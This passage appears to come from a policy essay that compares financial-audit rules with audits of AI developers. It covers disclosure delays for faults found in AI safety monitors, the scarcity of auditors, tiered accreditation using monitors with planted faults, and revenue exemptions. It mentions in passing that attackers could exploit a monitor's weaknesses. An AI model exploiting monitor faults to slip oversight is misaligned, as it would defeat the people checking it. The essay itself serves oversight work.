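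A weak audit wastes money if officials and customers ignore it, and does harm if it makes them less careful. Nobody seems to have measured how people react to audits of AI developers, so neither side can be very confident about whether a weak audit is worse than none. The Karachi certificate suggests that the danger is greatest when the result is a simple pass, because buyers can display it without reading what the auditor examined. A report with a finding such as "misses 3%, against a promised 1%, in tests on customer-facing agents only" is harder to use that way.

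The PCAOB has a rule that could make findings harder to ignore. When its inspectors criticise a firm's system of quality control, the criticism stays secret for twelve months and becomes public only if the firm fails to fix the problem. An AI developer could likewise have a fixed period, probably much shorter than a year, to repair its monitor and let the auditor test it again. This would keep the weakness secret from attackers while they could still exploit it, and give the company a reason to repair it without an official order. If the company missed the deadline, the public would learn that the fault remained, though the auditor might still have to withhold the details of how to exploit it.

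### Would strict rules leave too few auditors?

Every requirement for auditors makes it harder to become one, and there are too few already. The accounting reforms of 2002 drove some firms out of the market. *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality* (DeFond and Lennox, 2011) counted more than 600 small audit firms that stopped auditing listed companies after the reforms. But losing them may well have improved the market, because they were worse on average than the firms that stayed, and the auditors who replaced them were more willing to warn that a company might fail.

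The same experiment would be too risky for AI. Accounting could lose hundreds of firms and still have enough, but if three of ten AI evaluators quit, some developers might be unable to find one with the right skills and no conflict of interest. A very small market would also weaken the regulator, because a board would hesitate to expel one of only three accredited auditors. It would be similarly hard today to close one of the four accounting firms that audit most large companies.

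The EU's Code deals with scarcity by excusing a developer that has searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to appoint one. That is practical, but a developer that didn't want an evaluator could offer too little time, money or access, then report that nobody suitable had accepted. The AI Office should therefore ask whom the developer approached and why they declined. Illinois instead lets an auditor meet the requirement by contracting specialists. This helps small firms qualify, but it also lets in a large accounting firm that knows little about AI and hires one expert for the audit.

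Accrediting auditors by tier and specialty seems better than holding them all to a single high standard. A three-person biosecurity group could qualify to judge biological risks and work under a lead auditor who is responsible for the whole audit. The entry test should measure skill, because requirements for size or years in business would exclude most of the organisations that know the subject. For example, the accrediting body could give applicants a monitor with ten planted faults and count how many they find, using new faults each time so that nobody could learn the answers.

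Desai also worries that expensive audits could shut out small developers. Illinois has largely avoided this by exempting developers with revenue of $500 million or less. If a full-time audit team costs $3 million a year, the smallest company covered would pay about 0.6% of its revenue. However, a small company could train a very dangerous model before it had many customers, and it would not need an audit until 90 days after it first qualified as a large developer.
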